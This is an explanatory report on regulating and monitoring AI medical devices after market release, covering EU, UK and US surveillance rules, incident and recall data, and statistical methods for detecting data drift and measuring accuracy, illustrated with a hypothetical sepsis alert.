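| Article | What the manufacturer must do | What this means for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | Run a surveillance system, suited to the device's type and risk, that actively gathers and analyzes data on quality, performance and safety | Waiting for complaints is not enough |
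| 84 | Base the system on a written surveillance plan | The plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefits and risks |
| 85 | For the lowest-risk devices (class I), summarize the results in a report and update it when necessary | Probably does not apply, because software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher |
| 86 | For higher classes, write a periodic safety update report, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for classes IIb and III | The report must estimate, where practicable, how many people the device is used on and how often |

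FDA's list of monitoring questions includes no equivalent of the threshold values. These values are a limited safeguard, because the manufacturer chooses them and the regulation does not require them to concern sensitivity or any other measure of accuracy.

*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) explains that Article 87 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, and Article 88 requires them to look for trends in less serious ones. Trend reporting could in principle reveal a slow decline, because it can pick up a rise in errors that are individually minor. But it relies on someone noticing each error and telling the manufacturer.

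### The AI Act, and the plan to bring PCCPs to Europe

The EU's AI Act adds a monitoring duty specifically for AI in Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk, because the category includes any that need certification by an outside body. Article 26 also requires hospitals to follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, report serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months of logs would be enough to investigate a sudden failure, but not the drift in the veterans' hospitals, which took years to develop.

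Medical devices do not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements until August 2028, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed them (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, so its monitoring duty should start for devices at the same time. The European Commission has until August 2, 2027 to decide which of the Act's requirements to limit where device law already gives equivalent protection. The monitoring duty could be one of them, because device law already requires surveillance.

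The AI Act also provides for planned updates. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the European check that a product meets the rules, when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment are exempt. This resembles a PCCP, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. The Act's idea of a substantial modification also does not match any concept in the Medical Device Regulation. A manufacturer must satisfy both laws, so an update that is exempt under one may still need review under the other. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the EU currently has no equivalent of a PCCP.

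In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the Medical Device Regulation that would introduce PCCPs by name. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still agree on the text. Freyer and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028. They welcome PCCPs but think the plans will cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. They also want guidance on monitoring and reassessing changes outside a plan. One author works for Philips, a large device manufacturer, though they also warn that other parts of the reform could weaken oversight.

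Surveillance regulations that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 require manufacturers to keep a surveillance plan, report serious incidents (generally within 15 days) and periodically summarize their findings. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US each spent 2026 moving more of their oversight of medical AI from approval into real-world use. This brings companies conditional authorization and new monitoring duties. Harvey thinks the shift could benefit patients, but only if governments enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

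### Why incident reports miss gradual decline

If the sensitivity of the sepsis alert falls from 80% to 70% over a year, it will miss 150 of every 500 septic patients instead of 100. With 500 such patients a month, that is 50 more missed cases each month, but no one can tell from a missed patient's chart whether the alert would have caught that case a year earlier. A nurse or doctor who discovers a missed case has little reason to report a malfunction, because even a device that works as advertised misses one case in five.

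Staff may not connect a missed case of sepsis with the device. Unlike a false alarm, which interrupts someone, a missed case produces no alert, and the doctor who later diagnoses the patient may never check whether the device should have produced one.

Babic and colleagues make the same point about risk estimates. If a device gives one patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the estimate may still have been right. But if it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, the estimate is too high. An incident report describes one patient, so it cannot reveal this error. Babic and colleagues also describe a triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. No malfunction has hurt anyone, so nobody files a report, and the manufacturer may never learn that its product has stopped being useful.

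For these reasons, they conclude that concept drift and covariate shift are not reportable events in the US system. A change in a hospital's patients is certainly not an "adverse event". The position is less clear when the change has made the device substantially less accurate, because US rules count a failure to perform as intended as a malfunction. A manufacturer that measured a sensitivity of 60% in a device it sells as having 80% would have trouble arguing that nothing reportable had happened. But the reporting rules do not require it to measure sensitivity, and they may even discourage a cautious company from doing so, since a bad result could create a duty to report.

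### What the FDA database contains

Babic and colleagues also matched AI devices that FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route with reports filed between 2010 and 2023, and obtained 943 reports for a set of 823 devices.

Most of the reports came from very few products. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of them and a home blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, which is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, where the four largest product categories contain 82%. Either way, the database contains almost no reports on most AI devices.

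A product may have many reports because its manufacturer reports more diligently or because more people use it, so a high count does not mean that the product is bad. MAUDE does not record how often a device is used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its report counts. A periodic safety update report under the EU rules should at least contain an estimate of use.

Many of the reports also have little to do with AI. Several glucose monitor reports describe user mistakes, such as inserting an expired test strip. Two reports record deaths, and in both the family member who called the company did not blame the device. In another report, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to one of its human analysts.

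Missing information makes the database even less useful for detecting drift. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. An analyst would need both to detect a decline at one hospital or after one software update.

Babic and colleagues suggest that each manufacturer file a quarterly report alongside the incident reports. It would record significant updates to the training data, changes in where and how hospitals use the device, and performance in different groups of patients. This would help only with changes the manufacturer knows about, and the manufacturer may not have known about the mammography upgrade in Scotland.

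### What recalls add

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product already on sale, and for software it may be just a patch. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorization. The share will eventually be higher, because many devices had been on sale for less than 458 days when the study ended.

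An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar rate of 5.8% among devices cleared by July 2023. It also found that recalls and adverse event reports were less common than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. AI devices may well be safer than devices like infusion pumps, since most of them analyze images and don't touch the patient, but their faults may also be harder to see.

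Ren and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, and found no incident reports or notices for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled. The search relied on device and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some matches. Even so, an empty record in these databases is poor evidence that a device works well.

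The recalls provide little evidence about drift. The problems recorded most often for recalled devices involved how people used them, software faults, and unexpected output. A loss of accuracy could have caused some of the unexpected output, but the coding system has no category for it.

Testing before approval may reduce the risk of a recall. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap was much smaller after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical imaging device with no reported problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but both estimates were uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

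### How many hospitals test their models

Incident reports and recalls reveal little about accuracy, so monitoring depends heavily on whether hospitals test models themselves. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have done this testing.

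These figures probably overstate the amount of monitoring. Hospitals described their own practice, and a single test before launch could count as an evaluation. The invented hospital could truthfully report that it had tested its sepsis alert for accuracy, even if it never checked how the alert performed the following winter. The survey also covered predictive models in general, many of which are not FDA-regulated devices.

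Sandalow and colleagues also say that some academic centers can afford to monitor their models, but many rural and poorly funded hospitals cannot. The American Hospital Association adds that many of these hospitals have not adopted AI tools. If they do, they will probably rely on results from larger hospitals, even though the Epic model performed very differently across health systems.

Many European users don't know the rules. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, which Cuocolo and colleagues cite, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the device regulation and postmarket surveillance. Among those who did not use AI devices, the figure was 10%. The society then asked 14 experts to agree on recommendations. They want each hospital or department to have dedicated staff who collect performance data, ideally with partly automated systems,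 so that monitoring doesn't depend on individual doctors volunteering. They also want manufacturers to give users the device's original accuracy figures, with margins of error, and to present a review of current performance every six to 12 months. These radiologists' recommendations aren't legally binding, but a hospital could write most of them into a contract.

The number of devices that can be updated without a new review is harder to determine. FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to Afdideh and colleagues, but the totals usually quoted do not separate out those with a PCCP. A manufacturer that has a PCCP also may not have used it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one update that a manufacturer made under a PCCP, to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original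 sensitivity and specificity targets on patients kept out of training, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups. This is useful evidence about the release test, but it does not show how the new version performs in the hospitals that use it.

### The dispute over new monitoring rules

In September 2025 FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures organizations use, where their data come from, what prompts a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. FDA was particularly interested in methods already working at scale. MedTech Dive counted more than 100 replies, many of which treated the request as a first step toward new rules, although FDA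 had stressed that it proposed no policy.

Industry groups mostly opposed new requirements. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, argued that quality-system rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that extra rules could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances. It suggested that locked models may carry less risk and may not need postmarket monitoring.

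The case for using the existing rules is reasonable, because they already apply to every manufacturer, FDA inspectors already enforce them, and a single monitoring method would not suit both a sepsis alert and a tool that sharpens MRI images. But the argument about locked models is weak, because the veterans' kidney-injury models and Mia both went wrong without changing. A device with a PCCP is also normally locked between updates, so the association's exemption could cover most of its time in use.

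The existing rules also depend on how well companies follow them. RAPS lists complaint handling and feedback among the most common problems FDA inspectors have recorded under the new quality-system regulation. Those inspections covered all kinds of devices, but complaint handling and feedback are two of the controls the industry groups offered as sufficient.

Hospitals wanted more monitoring and wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association proposed requirements that increase with a device's risk, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. Its proposed standards for manufacturers would set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation, and rules on what to tell users. The association also asked FDA to add AI-specific fields to incident reports, such as one for a mismatch between the training data and the patients a device now serves. The American College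 of Surgeons likewise wanted vendors, not clinicians, to be responsible for monitoring.

The hospitals have a good argument, since the manufacturer knows how the model works, profits from it and can fix it. One manufacturer can also spread the cost of monitoring across hundreds of hospitals. But the manufacturer of a sepsis alert cannot calculate its sensitivity without knowing which patients had sepsis, and that information is in the hospitals' records. If only manufacturers had a duty to monitor, they would depend on hospitals that have no obligation to share data and may have privacy or cost reasons not to. The association does not resolve this problem in its letter. It also asks FDA to exempt decision-support tools that fall outside the definition of a device, which would leave hospitals to monitor those tools.

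The association proposed that manufacturers with detailed monitoring plans should be able to get several uses of a product cleared with fewer applications. Like a PCCP, this would make monitoring more important.

Others asked for more than either group. The American Medical Informatics Association called for continuous monitoring of clinical outcomes, usability and fairness as well as accuracy, with institutions pooling their data (AMIA's *Washington Download*, 2025). Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed out that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and distress, which the usual measures rarely capture. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when a model involved in their care has been updated. Under a PCCP, the manufacturer has to tell users about updates, but the user is often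 a hospital, so the patient may not be told.

Pooling data would address the main weakness in both the industry's and the hospitals' positions. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, published a proposal for targeted surveillance in the same month as FDA's request. Sandalow and colleagues describe an approach in which public and private organizations would use shared registries of hospital data to retest higher-risk AI systems periodically. Comparing hospitals through a registry could reveal a decline too small for any one of them to detect. A registry would also be expensive, and FDA's digital health advisers, who discussed a central one for generative AI in 2024, thought it would be difficult to extend to every health system.

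### The ECRI contract

FDA has since given the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in Las Vegas about the contract on November 18, 2026, and ECRI (2026) confirmed it in a press release on December 3. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help build the framework and measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker did not give the contract's value, its timetable or the names of any hospitals.

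The contract could help with access to data, because ECRI sells no AI devices and would work directly with hospitals. If the hospitals that join are mainly academic centers that already monitor their models, the framework may be too demanding for the hospitals that most need help. The framework also creates no legal duty, so manufacturers and hospitals will be free to ignore it unless FDA writes it into guidance, section 522 orders or the conditions of authorization.

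ECRI also runs a problem-reporting network, which it expanded in August 2026 to cover AI errors in patient care (ECRI, 2026). By November it had begun to receive reports. The network may pick up errors that fall short of FDA's reporting threshold, including errors in software that is not legally a device. But it relies on staff to notice and report problems, so it would probably also miss a gradual fall in sensitivity.

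## Detecting changes in the data before outcomes are known

A hospital cannot immediately tell whether its sepsis alert is still accurate. If a panel of clinicians decides who had sepsis, their decisions come weeks after the alerts. Nobody can score a prediction of death within 14 days until the 14 days have passed, and checking an X-ray model may mean paying radiologists to read the images again. But the hospital has each model's inputs and outputs as soon as the model runs, so monitoring teams can watch these first and treat a change in them as a reason to check accuracy sooner.

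Banks have a similar problem. A credit model predicts whether a customer will default within, say, 12 months, and a lender does not want to wait a year to learn that the model has stopped working. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that lenders instead check whether current customers still resemble those in the data used to build the model. The population stability index, one of the most common drift measures, became popular in banking.

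### Setting up the comparison

A drift test checks whether two batches of data differ by more than chance would explain. The team first has to choose a reference period to compare new data against. A manufacturer can use the data on which it validated the device, to check whether hospitals are still using it on similar patients. A hospital rarely has those data, so it might use data from the months when it tested the model locally. Comparing each January with the previous one keeps normal seasonal changes from setting off an alarm every winter. A reference period that moves forward each month is good for catching sudden changes but can miss slow ones, because each month differs little from the last.

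The monitored **variables** should include the inputs, the share of each input that is missing, and the model's outputs. Watching only the average output is risky because, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, two inputs can shift in opposite directions and their effects on the average can cancel out.

The **window** is the stretch of recent data used in each comparison. A longer window includes more patients but delays the alarm. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of seven Toronto hospitals, used a 14-day window, partly because the average stay was just under two weeks. The team should also count patients rather than scores. A model that scores each inpatient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, and if these are counted as 96 separate patients, many chance differences will appear statistically significant.

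The team then picks a test to suit the data and sets the alarm level. At the usual 5% level, a weekly test on one variable gives two or three false alarms a year. The Toronto model had 91 inputs, so testing each one weekly at that level would give four or five false alarms a week. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests solves this but makes real changes harder to detect.

### Testing one variable at a time

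The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** suits a numerical input such as lactate, or the risk score itself. For each value, the team calculates the share of patients in each period with that value or lower. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If the gap is largest at a lactate of 2, with 70% of patients at or below that level in the reference period and 62% this month, the statistic is 0.08.

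Whether a gap of 0.08 triggers an alarm depends on the number of patients. At the 5% level, the limit is roughly 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of patients in the two periods. With 500 patients in each period, the limit is 0.086, so 0.08 does not trigger an alarm. With the invented hospital's 10,000 patients a month, the limit is 0.019, so a gap of two percentage points would be enough.

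At that size the test is too sensitive to be much use on its own. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, the test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about once or twice in 1,000 tries. The change is real but too small to justify rebuilding a model. The test also requires values with a natural order, so it does not suit a variable such as where the patient was admitted from. Dolin and colleagues recommend it for moderate sample sizes and prefer the related Anderson-Darling test where rare, extreme values matter most.

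The **population stability index** (PSI) works on categories, or on numbers sorted into bins. If *q* is a bin's share of patients in the reference period and *p* is its share now, then

PSI = sum over all bins of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

Suppose 50% of the reference patients were under 65, and 60% of current patients are. The under-65 bin contributes 0.10 × ln(0.60/0.50), or 0.018, and the older bin contributes −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50), or 0.022, so the PSI is about 0.04.

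The usual rule of thumb, which du Pisanie and colleagues trace to a credit-scoring text by Lewis, is that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. The move from 50/50 to 60/40 therefore counts as no substantial change. With two bins that start out equal, the PSI does not reach 0.1 until the split is about 66/34, or 0.25 until it is about 74/26, and a hospital might well want to know about smaller shifts.

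The cut-offs also ignore sample size and the number of bins. When nothing has changed, the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of patients in the two periods, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) confirmed this in simulations in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*. With two bins, the PSI would exceed 0.077 by chance in 5% of comparisons with 100 patients in each period, and 0.019 with 400. A PSI of 0.04 could therefore easily be noise at a hospital with 100 patients per period, but probably not at one with 400.

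With ten bins and 200 patients in each period, a stable population would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 patients in each period, 0.1 is about 30 times the level that chance would explain. The cut-offs are a convention from lending and are not based on harm to patients. A hospital could use the chi-square limit to decide whether a change is real, then judge separately whether it is large enough to matter clinically.

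Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 records in each period and at least five expected in each bin. An empty bin makes the PSI infinite, so small bins need merging.

Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size that does not grow with sample size. It divides each bin's change by the standard deviation of membership in that bin, √(*q*(1 − *q*)), and takes a weighted average of the results. The bank's half-point change scores 0.01, well below their suggested threshold of 0.1. The move to 60/40 scores 0.2, so this rule flags a change that the PSI's rule does not. Their threshold is also a rule of thumb, based on simulated credit data.

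### Testing images

An X-ray contains far too many pixels to test one by one. A **kernel two-sample test** first has a neural network reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers, perhaps a few hundred. A formula called a kernel then gives any two images a similarity score. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), comes from three averages:

MMD² = average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new images

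If the two batches come from the same source, the result is close to zero. To judge whether the result is too large to be due to chance, the computer pools all the images, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates, perhaps 999 times. If nine of the shuffled results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 1%.

A **classifier test** is easier to explain. The team labels the images "old" or "new", trains a network to tell them apart using some of the images, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess. With 1,000 test images, half of them old, guessing would give 530 or more correct answers only about 3% of the time. Neither method requires diagnoses for the new patients.

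*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared the two methods on 130,486 retinal photographs from diabetes screening. It also tested a third method, which applies Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the monitored model's outputs. The classifier test did best overall. With 500 training images and 500 test images from each period, it always detected a switch to patients with other eye diseases or to photographs of merely adequate quality. When the new photographs were too poor to interpret, 100 training images and 50 test images were enough.

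A switch from 60% women to all women was much harder to detect. The classifier test needed 30,000 training images to detect it 79% of the time, and the other methods failed. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Most of these simulated shifts were extreme, with every new patient belonging to one group, so a hospital would probably need more images to detect an ordinary change.

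### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on a known change in the data. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that checked each image for 14 findings. In March 2020, an uncommon pattern of lung damage suddenly became frequent, while patients with other illnesses stayed away.

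The researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. When a period had too few patients, they lengthened it. They reduced each image to 512 numbers, combined these with the model's 14 outputs, and applied MMD to the result. This detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Meanwhile, the model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed.

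Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy. An alarm can be a nuisance if the model is still working, and the alarm in their study was not evidence that the model had failed. But it was a good reason to check, because the steady AUROC is weaker evidence that the model was working than it seems. An average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them, and in the study's simulated shifts, measures for single findings moved more than the averages did. Software had also extracted the "true" findings from radiologists' reports, and a change in patients can affect the accuracy of that software too.

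Some simulated shifts were also harder to detect than others. Replacing 5% of a batch with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but with patients aged 65 or over it took 30%. Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images in each batch, the test detected an increase in men only once their X-rays had replaced 40% of the batch, and with 500 images it never detected the increase. A large radiology service might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

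The Toronto study found similar gaps in detection when it used hospital records. Its method applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicted death. The method detected changes in how often two blood tests were done, which accompanied the drop in accuracy among patients with respiratory disease. It did not react when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The researchers found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one period, but they found one in April 2020 when they used the 14-day windows.

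### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that an alarm can correctly detect a change that has no effect on a model's outputs. The researchers used a chest X-ray model that turns each image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculates its outputs from them. They altered these numbers in a way that cancels out in the final calculation, so every output stayed the same. A drift test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

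They then changed the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and different brightness. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. They measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened (1 if the patient had the condition, 0 if not). The shift in the average predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much the Brier score worsened. Estimates based on this shift had about half the error of assuming the average worsening every time.

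For loss of AUROC, though, that signal did worse than assuming the average, and a test on the internal numbers did best. So a team has to decide which kind of failure it is worried about before choosing a signal. The image changes were artificial, and both models had an AUROC below the researchers' own minimum of 0.75. Two better models gave the same result in the trials where the outputs stayed fixed.

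Another approach is to look for disagreement between models. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a network whose final layer can produce many slightly different versions of the model, all consistent with the training data. On familiar patients, these versions mostly agree with the deployed model. For each of many batches of familiar patients, the researchers record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the deployed model. They then calculate the same figure for new patients and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded rates. The idea is that a shift does little harm if all the plausible versions still give the same answers.

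They trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using hospital data from before 2018. Its accuracy barely fell in later years, and their method raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, accuracy fell clearly. Their method detected the shift, but all the simpler tests did too, so its main benefit is fewer false alarms.

The method is also erratic with small samples. With 50 cases, it detected a harmful shift in lymph-node slides 99% of the time, compared with 69% for a version of MMD and 59% for a classifier test. In heart disease data, its detection rate was only 69% and varied widely between runs, while the classifier test reached 98%. The method's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data have changed. A hospital could not easily add the method to a purchased device, because it requires access to the neural network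 and a special final layer.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shifts caused by changes in the population from those caused by faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. The method recreates both on older data with known outcomes, then estimates the model's current accuracy and how much a repair would help. In tests with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates. The Boston hospital's new item codes would count as a software fault of this kind, and the remedy there was to map the codes rather than retrain on the new data.

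### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A team can sometimes estimate a model's accuracy before any outcomes are known. One way is to use the model's predicted risks. If the model is well calibrated and the patients it flags for sepsis have an average predicted risk of 30%, about 30% of them should have sepsis. That percentage is an estimate of the model's positive predictive value.

The estimate is accurate only if the model's predicted risks are well calibrated. Suppose, for simplicity, that the invented sepsis model gives every flagged patient a risk of 30%. When sepsis becomes half as common, the true positive predictive value falls to 17%, but the estimate stays at 30%. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) found that models calibrated on old data can also become miscalibrated when the inputs change. Its method corrects this by giving more weight to old cases that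 resemble the new ones, which works only if the relation between inputs and outcome has stayed the same.

If the team is willing to assume a pure prevalence shift, it can do better. Sensitivity and specificity then stay at 80% and 90%, and the share of patients flagged depends only on the prevalence *p*:

share flagged = 0.80 × *p* + 0.10 × (1 − *p*)

In the month when sepsis was rarer, the device flagged 1,175 of 10,000 patients, or 11.75%. Solving for *p* gives the correct value, 2.5%, which implies a positive predictive value of 17%.

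Now suppose that prevalence is still 5% but a new laboratory analyzer has lowered specificity to 88%. The device flags 400 patients with sepsis and 1,140 without, or 15.4% of all patients. The same equation gives a prevalence of 7.7% and a positive predictive value of 40%, but the true predictive value has fallen from 30% to 26%. The estimate has moved in the wrong direction, and the number of alerts alone is not enough to detect the error.

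Other estimators also work only under certain conditions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) describes earlier methods that assume covariate shift, require a known outcome rate, or need access to the model's internals. Its own method allows the outcome rate and a few inputs to change together, which is more realistic but still an assumption.

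A planned change of equipment is a more promising case, because the team knows what will change. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) generates versions of existing chest X-rays as they might look if the scanner or the patients had been different, and measures the model's performance on them. The predicted changes in performance correlated at 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. The effects of changes in patients were harder to predict than those of changes in scanner.

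A small number of confirmed diagnoses can also make the assumptions less important. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the model's predictions in place of most of the missing outcomes, then corrects the resulting bias with a small set of true outcomes. For a hospital that can review 50 charts a month but not 500, this seems better than relying on no outcomes at all.

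### Changes that leave the inputs the same

Concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccines existed to predict death from COVID-19. Once most patients were vaccinated, it would dangerously overestimate their risk. If vaccination status is not among its inputs, the model will predict the same risk as before for patients with the same recorded data, even though their actual risk is now lower.

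A fixed model calculates its outputs from its inputs, so if the mix of inputs is unchanged, the mix of outputs is too. Methods that use only inputs and outputs, including disagreement between models, then have nothing to detect, even with a larger sample or a better test.

Many cases of concept drift also change the input data. When the hypothetical hospital made lactate tests routine, a simple count would have shown the jump in tests. But a new definition of sepsis might not change any input, so a lack of drift alerts is never a reason to stop measuring accuracy.

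### Which methods suit which sites

| Site | Sensible starting point | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hospital | Counts of alerts and missing inputs | Needs no access to the model and little expertise | Misses modest changes |
| Large hospital, model using patient records | PSI or Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each input and on the risk score, with a minimum effect size | Shows which variable changed | Many tests, and blind to changes in how variables combine |
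| Imaging department | Share of positive results on each machine, then MMD on the outputs | Ignores image changes that do not affect the outputs | May need thousands of images, and does not show the cause |
| Manufacturer | Classifier test on images, or disagreement between models | Has the validation data, the network and the engineers | Depends on hospitals to send images |

A small hospital can plot its daily or weekly counts on a control chart, which shows them against limits based on a normal period. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies such charts to images. In a simulation of two months with 100 images a day, the charts detected images from a different source and children's X-rays among adults'. For a hospital with only a few scans a day, a chart of the share of positive results is probably more realistic.

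The jumps in recall rates at the Scottish breast-screening service are a good reason for imaging departments to start with simple counts. MMD is more useful for changes that are less obvious in a single rate.

Manufacturers have the best reason to use the classifier test, since it compares new images with the data that support the device's claims. Koch and colleagues think an outside auditor would find the test harder to use, because it takes technical knowledge of the product. Manufacturers could also pool images from many small hospitals to reach the necessary sample size. But pooling can hide a change at one hospital, so the manufacturer would still need a separate count for each.

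## Measuring accuracy once outcomes are known

A monitoring team checks a model's accuracy, either routinely or after a drift alarm, by comparing its outputs with what turned out to be true of the patients. The team must decide what counts as true, which patients to look up, how long to wait for outcomes, and how large a change should raise an alarm. It must also account for treatment, because a useful alert can prompt care that prevents the predicted event.

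### Choosing a reference standard

For the hypothetical sepsis alert, the most trustworthy reference standard is probably a panel of clinicians who read each chart afterwards, but their time is expensive. Diagnosis codes cost almost nothing, but hospitals use them inconsistently, as the dispute over Epic's sepsis figures showed. For an X-ray model, a second radiologist can read the images without seeing the software's output, and a later scan or biopsy may resolve unclear cases.

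Reviewers should not know whether the device raised an alert, because those who know may look harder for sepsis. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom a model has labeled high-risk for readmission.

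Small errors in the reference standard can distort measured sensitivity substantially when the condition is rare. Suppose the device flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. In one month, the reviewers recognize all 500 septic patients but also record sepsis in 2% of the 9,500 patients without it, which adds 190 false cases. The device flags 400 of the true cases and about 19 of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity is 419 out of 690, or 61%. If the reviewers' error rate stays constant, the team can still detect changes in accuracy, but new reviewers or new coding rules can make accuracy seem to change suddenly. Having the old and new reviewers read the same charts for a while would show how much of the change comes from the switch in reviewers.

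Software can do some of the reading. *Anna* describes a platform for veterinary hospitals that retrieves final diagnoses at regular intervals, such as every six months. The language model GPT-4o compares them with the classifier's predictions, and an expert reviews the disagreements. Staff also check a sample of GPT-4o's judgments by hand, since it could wrongly report agreement. Nobody rechecks the final diagnoses, so the method depends on the animals' records being accurate.

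### Which patients to check

A team that reviews only flagged patients, whom staff have usually examined already, can measure the device's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity. The 100 septic patients the device misses each month are among the 8,650 it did not flag. If nobody checks the unflagged patients, sensitivity appears to be 100%, and it would still appear so if the device missed 300. If staff happen to notice 20 of the missed cases, sensitivity appears to be 95%. Statisticians call this verification bias. It also affects ordinary diagnostic tests when only patients with a positive result go on to have a biopsy.

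The remedy is to review a random sample from both groups and weight the results. Suppose the team can read 600 charts a month and draws 200 from the 1,350 flagged patients and 400 from the 8,650 others. Each flagged chart then represents 6.75 patients, and each unflagged chart about 21.6. If the reviewers find 59 septic patients in the flagged sample and five in the unflagged one, the estimate is

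sensitivity = (59 × 6.75) / (59 × 6.75 + 5 × 21.6) = 79%

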